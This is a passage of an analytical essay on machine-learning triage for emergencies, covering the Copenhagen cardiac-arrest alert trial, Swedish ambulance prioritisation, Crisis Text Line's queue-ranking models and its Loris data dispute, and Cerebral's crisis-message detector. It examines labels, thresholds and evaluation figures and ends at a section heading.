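A detector helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a detector changed what dispatchers did on live calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of an arrest from everything said so far. When the probability crossed a threshold, the computer randomly assigned the call to a group in which a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen or to one in which the software recorded the alert but didn't show it.

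Dispatchers could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

The software processed 169,049 calls, and the trial randomised 5,242 of them. The registry later confirmed an arrest in 654 of the calls that met the trial's criteria, and these formed the main comparison:

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
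|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant, even though the software performed almost exactly as well as it had on the old recordings. Across all the calls it processed, its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity was 97.4%, while the dispatchers' sensitivity was 77.5%.

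### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues mainly blame non-compliance with the alerts. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers never recognised 22 of the 318 arrests, although the software had flagged every one. The researchers concede that they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also suggest that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and applied this to control-group calls, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

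Dispatchers had reason to doubt the alerts, because the centre saw about five a day and on average only one was real. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen tool as an example of software that does not explain its predictions. A dispatcher could reasonably have carried on with the questions after hearing that the patient was breathing and then seeing an unexplained alert, since most alerts were false.

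Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers in the two groups had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The total number of these emergency responses would have risen by only 2.7%, which a city with spare ambulances might well accept.

The design of the trial also left little room for improvement. It included only calls that triggered an alert, and dispatchers who were not shown the alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests among them, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a 10-point difference, which was impossible even if dispatchers followed every alert. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7. The trial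 therefore rules out a large improvement in recognition, but not a modest one.

The possible gain in time was small as well. Alerts appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. If the chance of survival falls by an estimated 10% a minute, a 20-second delay reduces it by about 3.5%, for example from 25% to about 24%. After recognising the arrest, dispatchers took about 48 seconds on average to begin CPR instructions. Shortening that step might help more people than detecting arrests faster.

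This result complicates the argument for separate urgency systems, because Corti's software had its own training data and a test on real outcomes but still didn't clearly improve the response. Researchers discovered this only when they measured what dispatchers did after an alert.

### Why the cardiac arrest label is unusually good

Blomberg and colleagues could count misses with some confidence because their labels came from outside the call. The registry records arrests in which a bystander or an ambulance crew attempted resuscitation, and in the trial the researchers linked calls to it using Denmark's personal identification numbers. An arrest therefore counted even if the dispatcher had thought the patient was drunk. The registry may omit arrests that nobody tried to treat. Most labels for distress messages depend on someone's interpretation of the words rather than on what people did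 at the patient's side.

The response doesn't change this label either, because the patient's heart had still stopped even if the crew saves them. With suicide risk, successful help can remove the evidence that it was needed. Suppose someone texts a crisis line planning to die tonight, and a counsellor persuades them to hand their medication to a friend. No death follows, and an outcome record looks the same as it would for a false alarm. Many crisis services also don't know who is writing, so they couldn't look up the outcome. Builders often have to use human judgement instead, such as the decisions of the counsellors who handled the conversations.

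Even in ambulance dispatch, most labels are weaker. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* cites Swedish research in which the dispatcher's priority matched the ambulance crew's assessment in 27% of priority 1 cases, 53% of priority 2 and 82% of priority 3. The crew is better placed to judge, but its assessment is still an opinion about priority, and the patient's condition may have changed since the call.

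Cardiac arrest is also easier to detect than urgency in general. The software has to recognise only one condition, and that condition always needs immediate treatment. A detector for distress also has to judge how soon the person needs help.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Spangler and colleagues studied a problem closer to judging general urgency, and to managing the queue of a crisis line. From 2021 to 2024, dispatchers in Uppsala and later Västmanland used the team's software when at least two priority 2 patients needed an ambulance and only one was available. The software calculated each patient's risk score from the answers to the dispatch questions and the nurse's notes, then marked the patient with the highest score.

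The score combined four predictions: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, transport to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and either admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The researchers weighted these 4:2:1:1. Because this mixture might not be the right definition of need, they tested the dispatchers' choices against the National Early Warning Score, a separate measure based on patients' vital signs.

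In 1,245 such situations, the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, because ties counted as correct. Dispatchers also decided faster with the software, taking a median of 96 seconds from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without it.

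The improvement in accuracy is fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial before reaching their planned 1,500 situations, and they acknowledge that whether the result is statistically significant could depend on the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, rate the trial at high risk of bias.

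Dispatchers did take the advice, though. They chose the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of situations when they could see the scores, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't. Some seem to have repeated the randomisation in the hope of getting a recommendation. They may have followed the advice partly because this software helped with a decision they already had to make. Following it also required no extra ambulance, since one was going to leave in any case, while accepting a false alert in Copenhagen meant sending a doctor to someone who didn't need one.

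### Language models in dispatch

Lee and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of AI in ambulance call-taking and dispatch published from January 2021 to August 2026. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. None of the 11 studies that developed new models tested them on independent data from elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues' system, one of the models in the review, assigned the right level of urgency in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. It reduced over-triage from 45.7% to 31.1% but raised under-triage from 6.7% to 8.1%. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how much worse it is to miss an urgent patient than to send an unnecessary ambulance, which accuracy doesn't reflect because it counts both errors equally.

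Two of the 18 studies used large language models, and neither involved real patients. In one, GPT-4o Mini's answers matched those of paramedics in 76.5% of written scenarios, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. That is encouraging for a small model from 2024, and it suggests that many of the mismatches came in cases where the paramedics also disagreed with each other. But the model was given finished descriptions, so the result is only weak evidence of how soon it would reach the same answer during a confused call. In the other study, language models played both dispatcher and caller, and physicians judged the advice appropriate in 91% of the simulated cases.

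A third application reviews calls after they have ended. *LogiDebrief* (2025) presents a system that turns call-taking manuals into formal rules and uses a language model to check whether the call-taker followed them. The system helped review 1,701 real American emergency calls and saved an estimated 312 hours of staff time, or about 11 minutes per call. These reviews could improve later calls by showing call-takers which questions they skip. In the Copenhagen recordings from 2014, dispatchers had asked about or discussed consciousness in 96% of the arrests they recognised, but in only 87% of those that the software alone caught.

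## The waiting queue at Crisis Text Line

At busy times, more people text Crisis Text Line than its volunteer counsellors can answer, and software sets the order in which they are answered. The Swedish dispatch nurses had much the same problem when they had one ambulance and several patients, but they had already questioned those patients. The software has only the few messages a texter sends before a counsellor replies.

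Counsellors at Crisis Text Line ask in turn about the four parts of imminent risk: suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. According to Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), about 20% of conversations involve suicidal thoughts and 3% involve imminent risk. Counsellors de-escalated 69% of the texters at imminent risk during the conversation, and emergency services were requested for the rest.

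The time limit isn't entirely settled. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026), a study of the service's conversations from 2017 to 2022, describes the last step as a 48-hour timeframe. Someone who planned to act in 36 hours would be at imminent risk under the 48-hour limit but not under the other.

The software orders the queue before a counsellor has asked any of these questions, so it has to predict the answers from the opening messages.

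### From a word list to neural networks

Crisis Text Line's first triage system, "Code Orange", dates from 2013 and used a list of 50 words that staff chose mostly by instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". If any of them appeared in the opening messages, the conversation turned orange and moved to the top of the queue. The system missed texters who were walking towards a bridge, and it promoted people who wrote that they were not suicidal or who were grieving for a friend who had died by suicide.

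Wallace (2016), in *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*, describes the early queue differently, saying that counsellors read all the waiting messages and chose whom to help by gut feeling. Both accounts could be true if the orange marks were only a guide. By 2016 counsellors no longer saw the queue. They clicked a button, and the system connected them to the texter it ranked as most urgent.

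The second version, which Crisis Text Line described in July 2017, learned its phrases from past conversations. The data team had tried several standard classifiers, but found that most ready-made tools suited formal language better than text messages. They built their own around pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a phrase and a high-risk conversation, it is

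PMI = log₂ [P(high risk, given the phrase) / P(high risk)]

Suppose that 300 of 10,000 past conversations were high-risk, or 3%. Three phrases with invented counts would score as follows:

| Phrase | Conversations with the phrase | High-risk among them | Share high-risk | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the bridge" | 40 | 12 | 30% | 3.3 |
| "depressed" | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 0.4 |
| "lost a friend" | 100 | 1 | 1% | −1.6 |

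A positive score counts towards a flag and a negative score counts against one. The software then has to combine the scores of all the phrases in a message, for example by adding them up. The method handles rare phrases poorly. A phrase that occurred in only one conversation would score 5.1, higher than "the bridge", if that conversation was high-risk.

Crisis Text Line published some paraphrased messages that the new version handled better. The new version flagged "Help me. I'm so depressed and just want to take my life", which contains none of the three words listed above. It stopped flagging "I'm in love with a girl who wouldn't even care if i died". The organisation counts the second as an avoided false alarm, though a counsellor would probably still want to ask that texter about suicide.

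The third version was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several deep neural networks. Neural networks can learn how the words in a sentence change one another's meaning, which separate phrase scores mostly can't capture. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes an evening in December 2017 when a viral Instagram post brought a record number of texters. The software moved someone who reported an overdose to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services located the person within an hour. The original word list had missed a similar message.

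### What the published figures leave out

Crisis Text Line tested the second version on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported an accuracy of 90.2%. If 3% of those texters were at imminent risk, software that never flagged anyone would have been 97% accurate. An accuracy of 90.2% would mean 980 errors in every 10,000 conversations, and very different detectors could make that many:

| Urgent texters missed, of 300 | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
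|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 100% | 23% |
| 150 | 830 | 50% | 15% |
| 300 | 680 | 0% | 0% |

The organisation didn't report what share of the conversations in its test sample were urgent. If it added extra urgent cases, as builders often do, the 90.2% would be more impressive, but it wouldn't describe performance on the real queue, where urgent cases are less common.

The comparison with the word list is more useful. The new version raised 52% fewer false alarms and had a 13% lower miss rate. Both figures are relative, so their value depends on the word list's own error rates. A 13% lower miss rate could mean missing about 35% of urgent texters instead of 40%, or about 9% instead of 10%. Either way, most of the improvement came from flagging fewer non-urgent texters. That still helps urgent texters, because anyone flagged by mistake may be ahead of them in the queue.

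Wallace reported that flagged messages were nine times as likely as unflagged ones to lead a counsellor to contact emergency services. This shows that the software had learned something about urgency. But if it flagged one conversation in ten, half of the emergency contacts would still have come from unflagged conversations.

Crisis Text Line reported that the third version of the software identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations. It gave no figure for false alarms, so the high sensitivity may just reflect a low threshold. An interview in Caring Magazine gives a similar figure, over 80% from a texter's first three messages, but that figure is for people with suicidal thoughts, a group several times larger than those at imminent risk.

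The 86% also depends on which texters were labelled. The organisation's training labels came from a survey that counsellors filled in after each conversation. If the test labels did too, the calculation left out texters who gave up before a counsellor answered. Texters whom the software wrongly sent to the back of the queue waited longest and so had the most time to give up. The true miss rate could therefore be higher than 14%.

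Crisis Text Line said it was "positioned to" serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. If "high-risk" means texters whom the software flagged, the figure excludes the urgent people it missed. The other 6% might have waited six minutes or two hours. On a quiet afternoon, nearly everyone might get an answer within five minutes without any triage, so a figure for midnight to 4 a.m., when the largest number of texters at imminent risk arrive, would be more informative. The Caring Magazine interview reports that high-risk texters waited an average of 39 seconds in the two days after an election, when volume rose fourfold. That is an impressive response time, but it too covers only the people the system recognised.

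### From high risk to "Suicide"

The second version was trained on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors later classified as high-risk, and the third on all conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide". This changed the training label from the level of danger to the subject of the conversation. Crisis Text Line reported the change without discussing it.

Crisis Text Line's *2025 National Mental Health Insights* (2026) reports the "Suicide" tag on 25.7% of conversations. If 3% of conversations still involve imminent risk, only about one in nine tagged conversations is urgent by the organisation's own definition. A model that predicted the tag perfectly would move about 2,570 of every 10,000 texters up the queue, including 2,270 who could safely wait longer than the 300 in imminent danger.

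There were reasonable grounds for the change. Neural networks need many examples, and the broader tag supplies several times as many. Counsellors may also agree more often on whether a conversation concerned suicide than on how dangerous it was. A texter whose first messages strongly suggest suicide may also be in more danger than one whose first messages barely hint at it. If so, the model's score would carry some information about urgency, even though the label it was trained on doesn't measure it.

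The 86% figure suggests that Crisis Text Line trained the model on a topic and then tested it on an urgent group. That could be a sensible compromise, and it supports the view that urgency labels matter most for testing. But nearly everyone at imminent risk is also talking about suicide, so a topic detector will catch most of them even if it can't detect urgency. The false alarms would show whether the model can distinguish them from the other eight people with the same tag, but the organisation didn't publish those.

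Low and colleagues offer some evidence on that distinction by comparing texters who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe with texters for whom the service requested emergency help. Their model measured how closely the messages resembled phrases for 49 known risk factors. Mentions of lethal means contributed about 20 times as much to its predictions as mentions of active suicidal thoughts and planning. This makes sense, because both groups had suicidal thoughts. A model trained to recognise the topic of suicide would learn to rely on words that did little to separate these two groups.

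The study doesn't settle the question. Low and colleagues left out intermediate cases, such as people with a plan but no date, which are probably the hardest to judge. Mentions of the police were among the stronger predictors, but some may have come from discussions about sending help, after the counsellor had already recognised the danger. The shortest excerpts they tested ran to 28 messages, far more than the queue software uses. The model improved when given more of the conversation, which suggests some evidence of urgency emerges only as people talk.

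Crisis Text Line has described a third label, "active rescue", which is its term for sending emergency services. In a Vox interview quoted by Best Practice AI, the organisation said it had looked for opening words "indicative of an active rescue". This label is closer to urgency than the "Suicide" tag, but it would again miss urgent texters who were helped successfully, because the 69% of imminent-risk texters whom counsellors de-escalated would count as negative examples.

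Even the original high-risk label had gaps. Nancy Lublin, the founder, said in Tri States Public Radio's *What We've Learned From The Data On Crisis Counseling Via Text Message* that in early 2019 the service adopted a policy of always asking about suicide. Before then, a counsellor might never have asked a texter who didn't raise the subject, and would then have had little reason to rate them as high-risk. The 2017 models learned from those ratings, so they probably learned most about people who state their danger openly, whom a word list is also most likely to find.

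### Sixty people and one counsellor a minute

Suppose that 60 people are waiting, that counsellors answer one person a minute, and that six of the 60 are in danger. With no triage, a person in danger is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, so their average place is 30.5. Now suppose the software moves a flagged group to the front and keeps everyone in order of arrival within each group. In both triage rows below, it finds five of the six people in danger:

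| Queue | Average place of flagged people | Expected place of the missed person | Average place of all six in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | – | – | 30.5 |
| 12 people flagged | 6.5 | 36.5 | 11.5 |
| 40 people flagged | 20.5 | 50.5 | 25.5 |

With 12 flags, triage is a large improvement for the group. Five people in danger get an answer about 24 minutes sooner, while the 54 people who aren't in danger wait about two minutes longer on average. But the sixth person in danger, whom the system misses, waits on average six minutes longer than they would without triage. A missed case is therefore worse here than in Copenhagen, where the dispatcher handled the call as usual if the software didn't raise an alert.

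With 40 flags, sensitivity is still five out of six, but most of the benefit is lost. On average, each extra flag moves both the flagged people and the missed person back half a place. The figures Crisis Text Line published for its neural networks are consistent with either row.

On an ordinary night, the "Suicide" label might not do much damage. If a quarter of the 60 people received the tag, a perfect topic detector would flag 15, and their average place in the queue would be 8. A perfect urgency detector would flag only the six in danger, for an average of 3.5. The gap could grow much wider if a viral post about suicide filled the queue with people who wanted to discuss it. The topic detector might then flag 40 of the 60, when the order of the queue matters most.

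Someone in eighth place waits about five minutes longer than someone in third. As with cardiac arrest, that delay could matter greatly to someone who has already taken an overdose, but much less to someone with a plan for tomorrow evening. Both fall within the label's 24-hour limit, so the label is rather coarse for ordering a queue in which waits differ by minutes.

New people also keep joining a real queue. If one new flagged person arrives every five minutes and goes ahead of everyone unflagged, the missed person's expected wait rises from 36.5 minutes to about 46. Under first come, first served, new arrivals would join behind the missed person and would not affect their wait.

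However, Wallace reported that automating the queue cut average waits by roughly 30%, because counsellors no longer spent time reading all the waiting messages. If that applied here, the missed person would wait about 26 minutes in the 12-flag queue, less than the 30.5 minutes they would have waited at the old speed. Some of the benefit of triage software may therefore have little to do with how well it detects urgency.

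A full ranking should also help people in urgent need whom a single flag would miss. Lublin said in 2020 that the algorithm "stack ranks" texters, so someone who scored just below the threshold would be near the front of the remaining queue instead of at a random place in it. This doesn't help a texter who opens with "hi" and scores close to zero. The system would need more information about that person, such as their answer to an automatic question while they wait. The software that Crisis Text Line described in *Detecting Crisis* read only the opening messages, but the organisation planned a model that would update its estimate during the conversation. How many people to flag depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm.

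### Consent and the Loris dispute

Crisis Text Line could improve on its word list because it had kept millions of conversations with people in distress. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), danah boyd, a technology scholar and founding board member, acknowledges that training the triage software means using one person's data to help another without direct consent. boyd struggled with this for years, partly because the signals in opening messages can be biased, and concluded that the organisation had a duty to keep improving the algorithm. Answering people in order of arrival would leave someone in the middle of a suicide attempt waiting behind people in no danger.

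The organisation also shared conversation data with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that Lublin founded and in which Crisis Text Line kept a significant stake. According to boyd, the original idea was to use lessons from the crisis line to train people in difficult conversations. Loris went on to sell software that helps customer-service agents judge a customer's mood and choose a reply. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022.

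Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details from the data and automatically sent every new texter its terms of service. In the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King questioned whether this amounted to "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". EPIC (2022), an American privacy organisation that had supported the crisis line's work on sharing data safely with academics, argued that commercial use crossed an ethical line however thoroughly the messages were anonymised. In the petition *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, a former volunteer objected to using intimate and trusting conversations to build artificial intelligence.

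Within days, Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* announced the end of the arrangement. The organisation asked Loris to delete the data, said the company had not accessed any since the start of 2020, and promised to make its terms easier to understand. boyd, who had voted to create Loris, wrote that "A ToS is not consent" and regretted the vote.

The case for using the same conversations to train triage software is much stronger, because the people who benefit are other texters in crisis, and a returning texter may benefit from their own earlier data. But the consent is no better, because someone who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to read the terms of service for either use. The automatic message is therefore weak evidence of consent, and the argument for triage has to rest on the benefit and on careful handling of the data.

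Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) now tells texters that automated processes may order the queue by the urgency of their crisis. Texters can ask the service to delete their identifying information and transcripts by sending "DELETE", although it can't recall anonymised data it has already shared. The agreement with Loris is over, but the policy still allows the organisation to share anonymised data with third parties "for any reason", which would permit a similar agreement.

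Asking for explicit consent before the conversation adds a step that could delay or deter a person in danger. Losing people's trust could also deter them. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks readers whether they would keep texting if the first reply told them that their words would help build a customer-support product. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, based on interviews with 39 young Americans who had experienced suicidal thoughts, lists perceived anonymity among the reasons for using these services. If the people most worried about privacy stay away or hold back, they lose help and the training data becomes less representative of them.

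Privacy also limits which models researchers can test. Low and colleagues ran two small open models on Crisis Text Line conversations on their own secure computer cluster, but used GPT-4o and Gemini only on public Reddit posts. This protected the texters, but it means the study can't show how well the stronger models of the time would have judged real crisis conversations, which is the evidence most needed to support using a single general model.

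In August 2026 Crisis Text Line (2026) joined a project by Common Sense Media, an American children's media organisation, to write safety standards for AI products that young people use. The standards will cover self-harm and suicidality, and the partners expect to publish the first set in late 2026 or early 2027. The announcement describes Crisis Text Line contributing expertise and doesn't mention it sharing conversations. Counsellors could help write realistic test cases without passing on texters' messages.

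## A crisis message detector at the telehealth company Cerebral

Cerebral is an American company that provides mental health care online. Most patients who message it have ordinary reasons, such as moving an appointment or asking about medication, whereas people text a crisis line because they are in distress. According to Cerebral's *Leveraging Data Science for Rapid Response to Mental Health Crises*, patients send it 5,000 to 10,000 messages on a typical day, and support staff read every one, so a message about suicide could wait hours to be read.

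In 2022 the company launched software to find such messages sooner. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the software and tested it during a month of live use. The technology is old by current standards. It weighs words and phrases in single messages, while newer systems use language models that read whole conversations. The study is still useful because the same design did very badly in one test and very well in another.

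### From a word filter to a specialist

Every ten minutes, a script collected patients' new messages and kept only those that contained at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness" and "feel terrible". In October 2022, this filter removed about 90% of messages.

A logistic regression scored the rest. This kind of model gives each phrase a weight, adds up the weights for the phrases in a message, and converts the total, z, into a probability:

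p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of −3 gives about 5%. The model used phrases of one to five words, and a phrase counted for more if it was rare in other messages. The training method gave many phrases a weight of zero, which helps when there are far more possible phrases than training examples.

If the probability was above the threshold, the script posted the message in Slack, a workplace chat program, with a link to the patient's record. A crisis specialist then marked the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. Specialists also contacted patients to judge their immediate risk and could call emergency contacts or local responders. The software therefore picked out patients for specialists, who decided how urgent each case was.

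Three people trained by crisis specialists labelled the training data. They marked a message as a crisis if it suggested thoughts of suicide, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence or self-injury without suicidal intent. They also marked ambiguous messages such as "I need help" as crises. The labellers agreed completely on 92.8% of a sample of 300 messages, far more often than the clinicians who rated urgency for Weilnhammer and colleagues.

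### The price of a missed crisis

The team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, they settled on 20.

That ratio implies a threshold. Let p be the probability that a message is a crisis, and let a false alarm cost one unit and a missed crisis 20. Ignoring the message then has an expected cost of 20p, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

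20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

If a message has a 10% probability of being a crisis message, the expected loss is 2.0 from ignoring it and 0.9 from flagging it, so the software should flag it. At 3%, the expected losses are 0.6 and 0.97, so it should not.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give a general version of this rule and note that it works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about five of every 100 messages that score 5% are crises. They also point out that false alarms should be given more weight where they delay care for someone else, so the right ratio for a busy crisis line might be lower than Cerebral's. In Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), Swaminathan argued that the people who use a model should choose its cut-off, rather than its developers.

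The published cut-off, however, was 1%. In a calibrated model, this would mean accepting up to 99 false alarms to find one crisis. The two numbers differ because the team chose the cut-off that gave the lowest total cost on labelled messages, rather than calculating it from the formula. The two methods agree only when the scores are calibrated.

The model's lowest scores understated the risk of a crisis. The published rates imply that 40 messages in the labelled test set scored below 1% and that two of them (5%) were crises, which is about the same risk as the formula's threshold. A lower cut-off partly compensates for scores that are too low. Chance may also have lowered the cut-off, since Wynants and colleagues warn that cut-offs chosen from small datasets are unstable. When a miss is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, one crisis message with a very low score can lower the cut-off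 considerably.

Live use distorted the scores in the opposite direction, making them too high on average. About a third of the training messages were crises, compared with 5.4% of the live messages that reached the model. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) shows that training on data with artificially many cases makes a model's scores too high. The calibration intercept, which is negative when scores are too high on average, fell to between −1.3 and −1.5 in the paper's cancer example. It was −1.43 in Cerebral's live month.

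Subtracting 1.43 from z gives a rough correction. With it, a live score of about 17% would mean a true probability of 4.8%, and a score of 1% would mean about 0.24%. A cut-off of 1% would therefore have been far more cautious in live use than the staff's ratio required. The team could have applied the ratio directly if it had first adjusted the scores to the live base rate.

### Two tests, two very different results

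Swaminathan and colleagues tested the model on labelled messages from April 2021 to April 2022, then on live messages from October 2022. The table covers only messages that passed the word filter. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen crisis message scores higher than a randomly chosen non-crisis message, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Labelled test set | Live month |
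|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 9,795 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | 5.4% |
| AUC | 0.82 | about 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |

Under the team's own penalties for errors, the detector did no better on the labelled set than flagging every message would have. It missed two crises and raised about 285 false alarms, for a total penalty of 325, compared with 323 for flagging everything.

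In the live month, specialists received about 25 flags a day, and two-thirds were correct. If specificity had stayed at 12%, they would have received about 280 a day, nearly all of them wrong. A company that relied only on the labelled test might reasonably have abandoned the software.

### Messages from the week before a crisis

The difference comes partly from how the team found its examples. They first labelled 596 random messages that had passed the filter, but only 17 were crisis messages, too few to train a model. They then used a record of patients who had reported a crisis, and labelled the messages those patients had written in the seven days before it. This added 606 messages, of which 365 were crisis messages.

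The other 241 are hard negatives, examples that should not trigger a flag but closely resemble ones that should. One patient wrote, "I used to want things, now I don't want anything". The researchers contrast this with "Thanks for helping me meet with someone", which is much easier to recognise as safe. They argue that the labelled test was harder than live use because the model had to distinguish people in crisis from people close to one, often the same people a few days earlier. In live use, it mostly had to distinguish crises from routine requests.

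Verily's crisis filter shows a similar effect. Nelson and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the safe messages in the company's own simulated set, but 14% of those in an outside set of messages about mental health. A specificity figure therefore means little without a description of the safe messages used to measure it.

Hard negatives can't explain all of Cerebral's gap, though. They made up only 29% of the labelled messages that were not crises, and the rest came from the random sample. Even if the model flagged every hard negative, its specificity of 12% means it must also have flagged about 83% of the ordinary messages, compared with 3% in the live month.

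The team also ran a check that seems to support its explanation. They randomly discarded non-crisis live messages until the share of crises matched that in the labelled set, and the AUC fell to 0.82. But the AUC is the probability that a random crisis message scores higher than a random non-crisis message, so discarding non-crisis messages at random shouldn't change it on average. Something else must have changed in the calculation.

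A higher live cut-off is another possible explanation. Half of the live messages that were not crises scored above 1.9%, and a quarter scored above 6.9%, so a cut-off of 1% would have flagged more than half. To flag only 3%, the software would have needed a cut-off above 6.9%, unless the published scores came from a different version of the model. The team had also retrained the model on all 1,202 labelled messages before the launch, which may have improved it.

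The lesson about hard negatives still matters for urgency detection, but it also raises a problem with the label. If a patient wrote a bleak message on Tuesday and reported a crisis on Thursday, a flag on Tuesday's message counted as a false alarm, because the labellers judged only the text. That flag might have been especially useful to a service that wants to help people before a crisis. Cerebral's record of crises could have supplied a better label, such as "reported a crisis within 48 hours", although it would have missed patients who never told anyone.

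### From nine hours to about ten minutes

In October 2022, the daily median time between a patient sending a crisis message and a specialist assessing it ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Before the software, responses to chat messages took over nine hours on average, according to an internal analysis. Stanford HAI puts the earlier wait at ten hours.

This comparison exaggerates the improvement in several ways. It compares an average with a median, and a few very long waits can greatly raise an average. If nine messages get a response in ten minutes and one waits 90 hours, the average is over nine hours and the median is ten minutes. The earlier figure also seems to cover chat messages in general, and staff may already have dealt with alarming ones sooner. The later figure measures the time until a specialist marks the flag, which may be before anyone has spoken to the patient, and it covers only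 the crises that the software found.

There was no comparison group either, so changes in staffing or in the number of messages could have contributed. The software probably still caused much of the improvement, because it moved a few messages a day out of a backlog of thousands. It could save more time than the software in Copenhagen because nobody had read the messages yet, whereas in Copenhagen a dispatcher was already talking to the caller when the alert appeared, so the alert could save only seconds.

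Most of the remaining delay came from the software, which took 8 to 11 minutes to post a message. A specialist usually responded within another minute. Running the script more often might have saved more time than improving the model. Swaminathan and colleagues didn't measure whether faster responses prevented suicide attempts or hospital admissions.

### The crises that nobody noticed

The researchers reviewed 17 crises that the software had missed during the live month. The filter had removed four of them because the messages used expressions missing from its list, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Adding phrases is an easy fix, but people can describe a wish to die in endless ways, and the model received only the messages that passed the filter.

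The team didn't review the roughly 270 false alarms. A review could have shown how many came from patients who were only days from a crisis. A missed message about past self-injury and a missed message about self-injury tonight count equally as errors in the sensitivity calculation. An analysis of urgency would also need to record, for each missed crisis, how long the patient waited and how soon they needed help.

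The published counts also conflict. The researchers give the size of the live test as 102,471 messages in some places and 120,471 in others. The smaller number is probably right, since it equals the messages that passed the filter plus those that did not. The filter missed four crises according to the text but 28 according to a table, and it is less clear which is right. The whole system found about 97% of the known crises if the filter missed four, or about 93% if it missed 28.

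Neither percentage accounts for crises that nobody noticed. To find crises the software had missed, the researchers relied on support staff to recognise them and pass them to a specialist, who recorded each miss in a spreadsheet. They assumed the software was right about every other message it did not flag. If both the software and the staff overlooked a patient in danger, the case was therefore counted as a correct negative, which raised the detector's specificity when it should have lowered its sensitivity.

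Even a very low rate of overlooked crises would matter, because the software left about 101,700 messages unflagged:

| Overlooked crises among unflagged messages | Number | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 102 | 81% |

These figures start from the lower count of known misses. Company policy required staff to send every crisis to the specialists, so the rate may have been very low, but the study can't show that. Checking directly would take a lot of reading. Even if clinicians read 3,000 random unflagged messages and found no crises, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

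A language model can narrow the search for cases that a classifier missed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 random conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. A separate classifier monitored users' conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. The researchers had a language model read each conversation four times, then sent clinical psychologists the cases that the model had flagged but the classifier had not.

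The psychologists found 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed a real risk. In 77 of them, Ash itself had given the user details of crisis services. The other three concerned self-injury, and in one of these the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. Without the audit, all 80 would have looked like conversations that the classifier was right not to flag.

Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work for Slingshot, describe their count as a lower bound because nobody read the conversations that both systems had cleared. They also used a stricter rule for the second half of the sample, sending a conversation for review only if the language model flagged it in at least three of four readings. Like Cerebral's team, they didn't study false alarms.

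### One label for four kinds of danger

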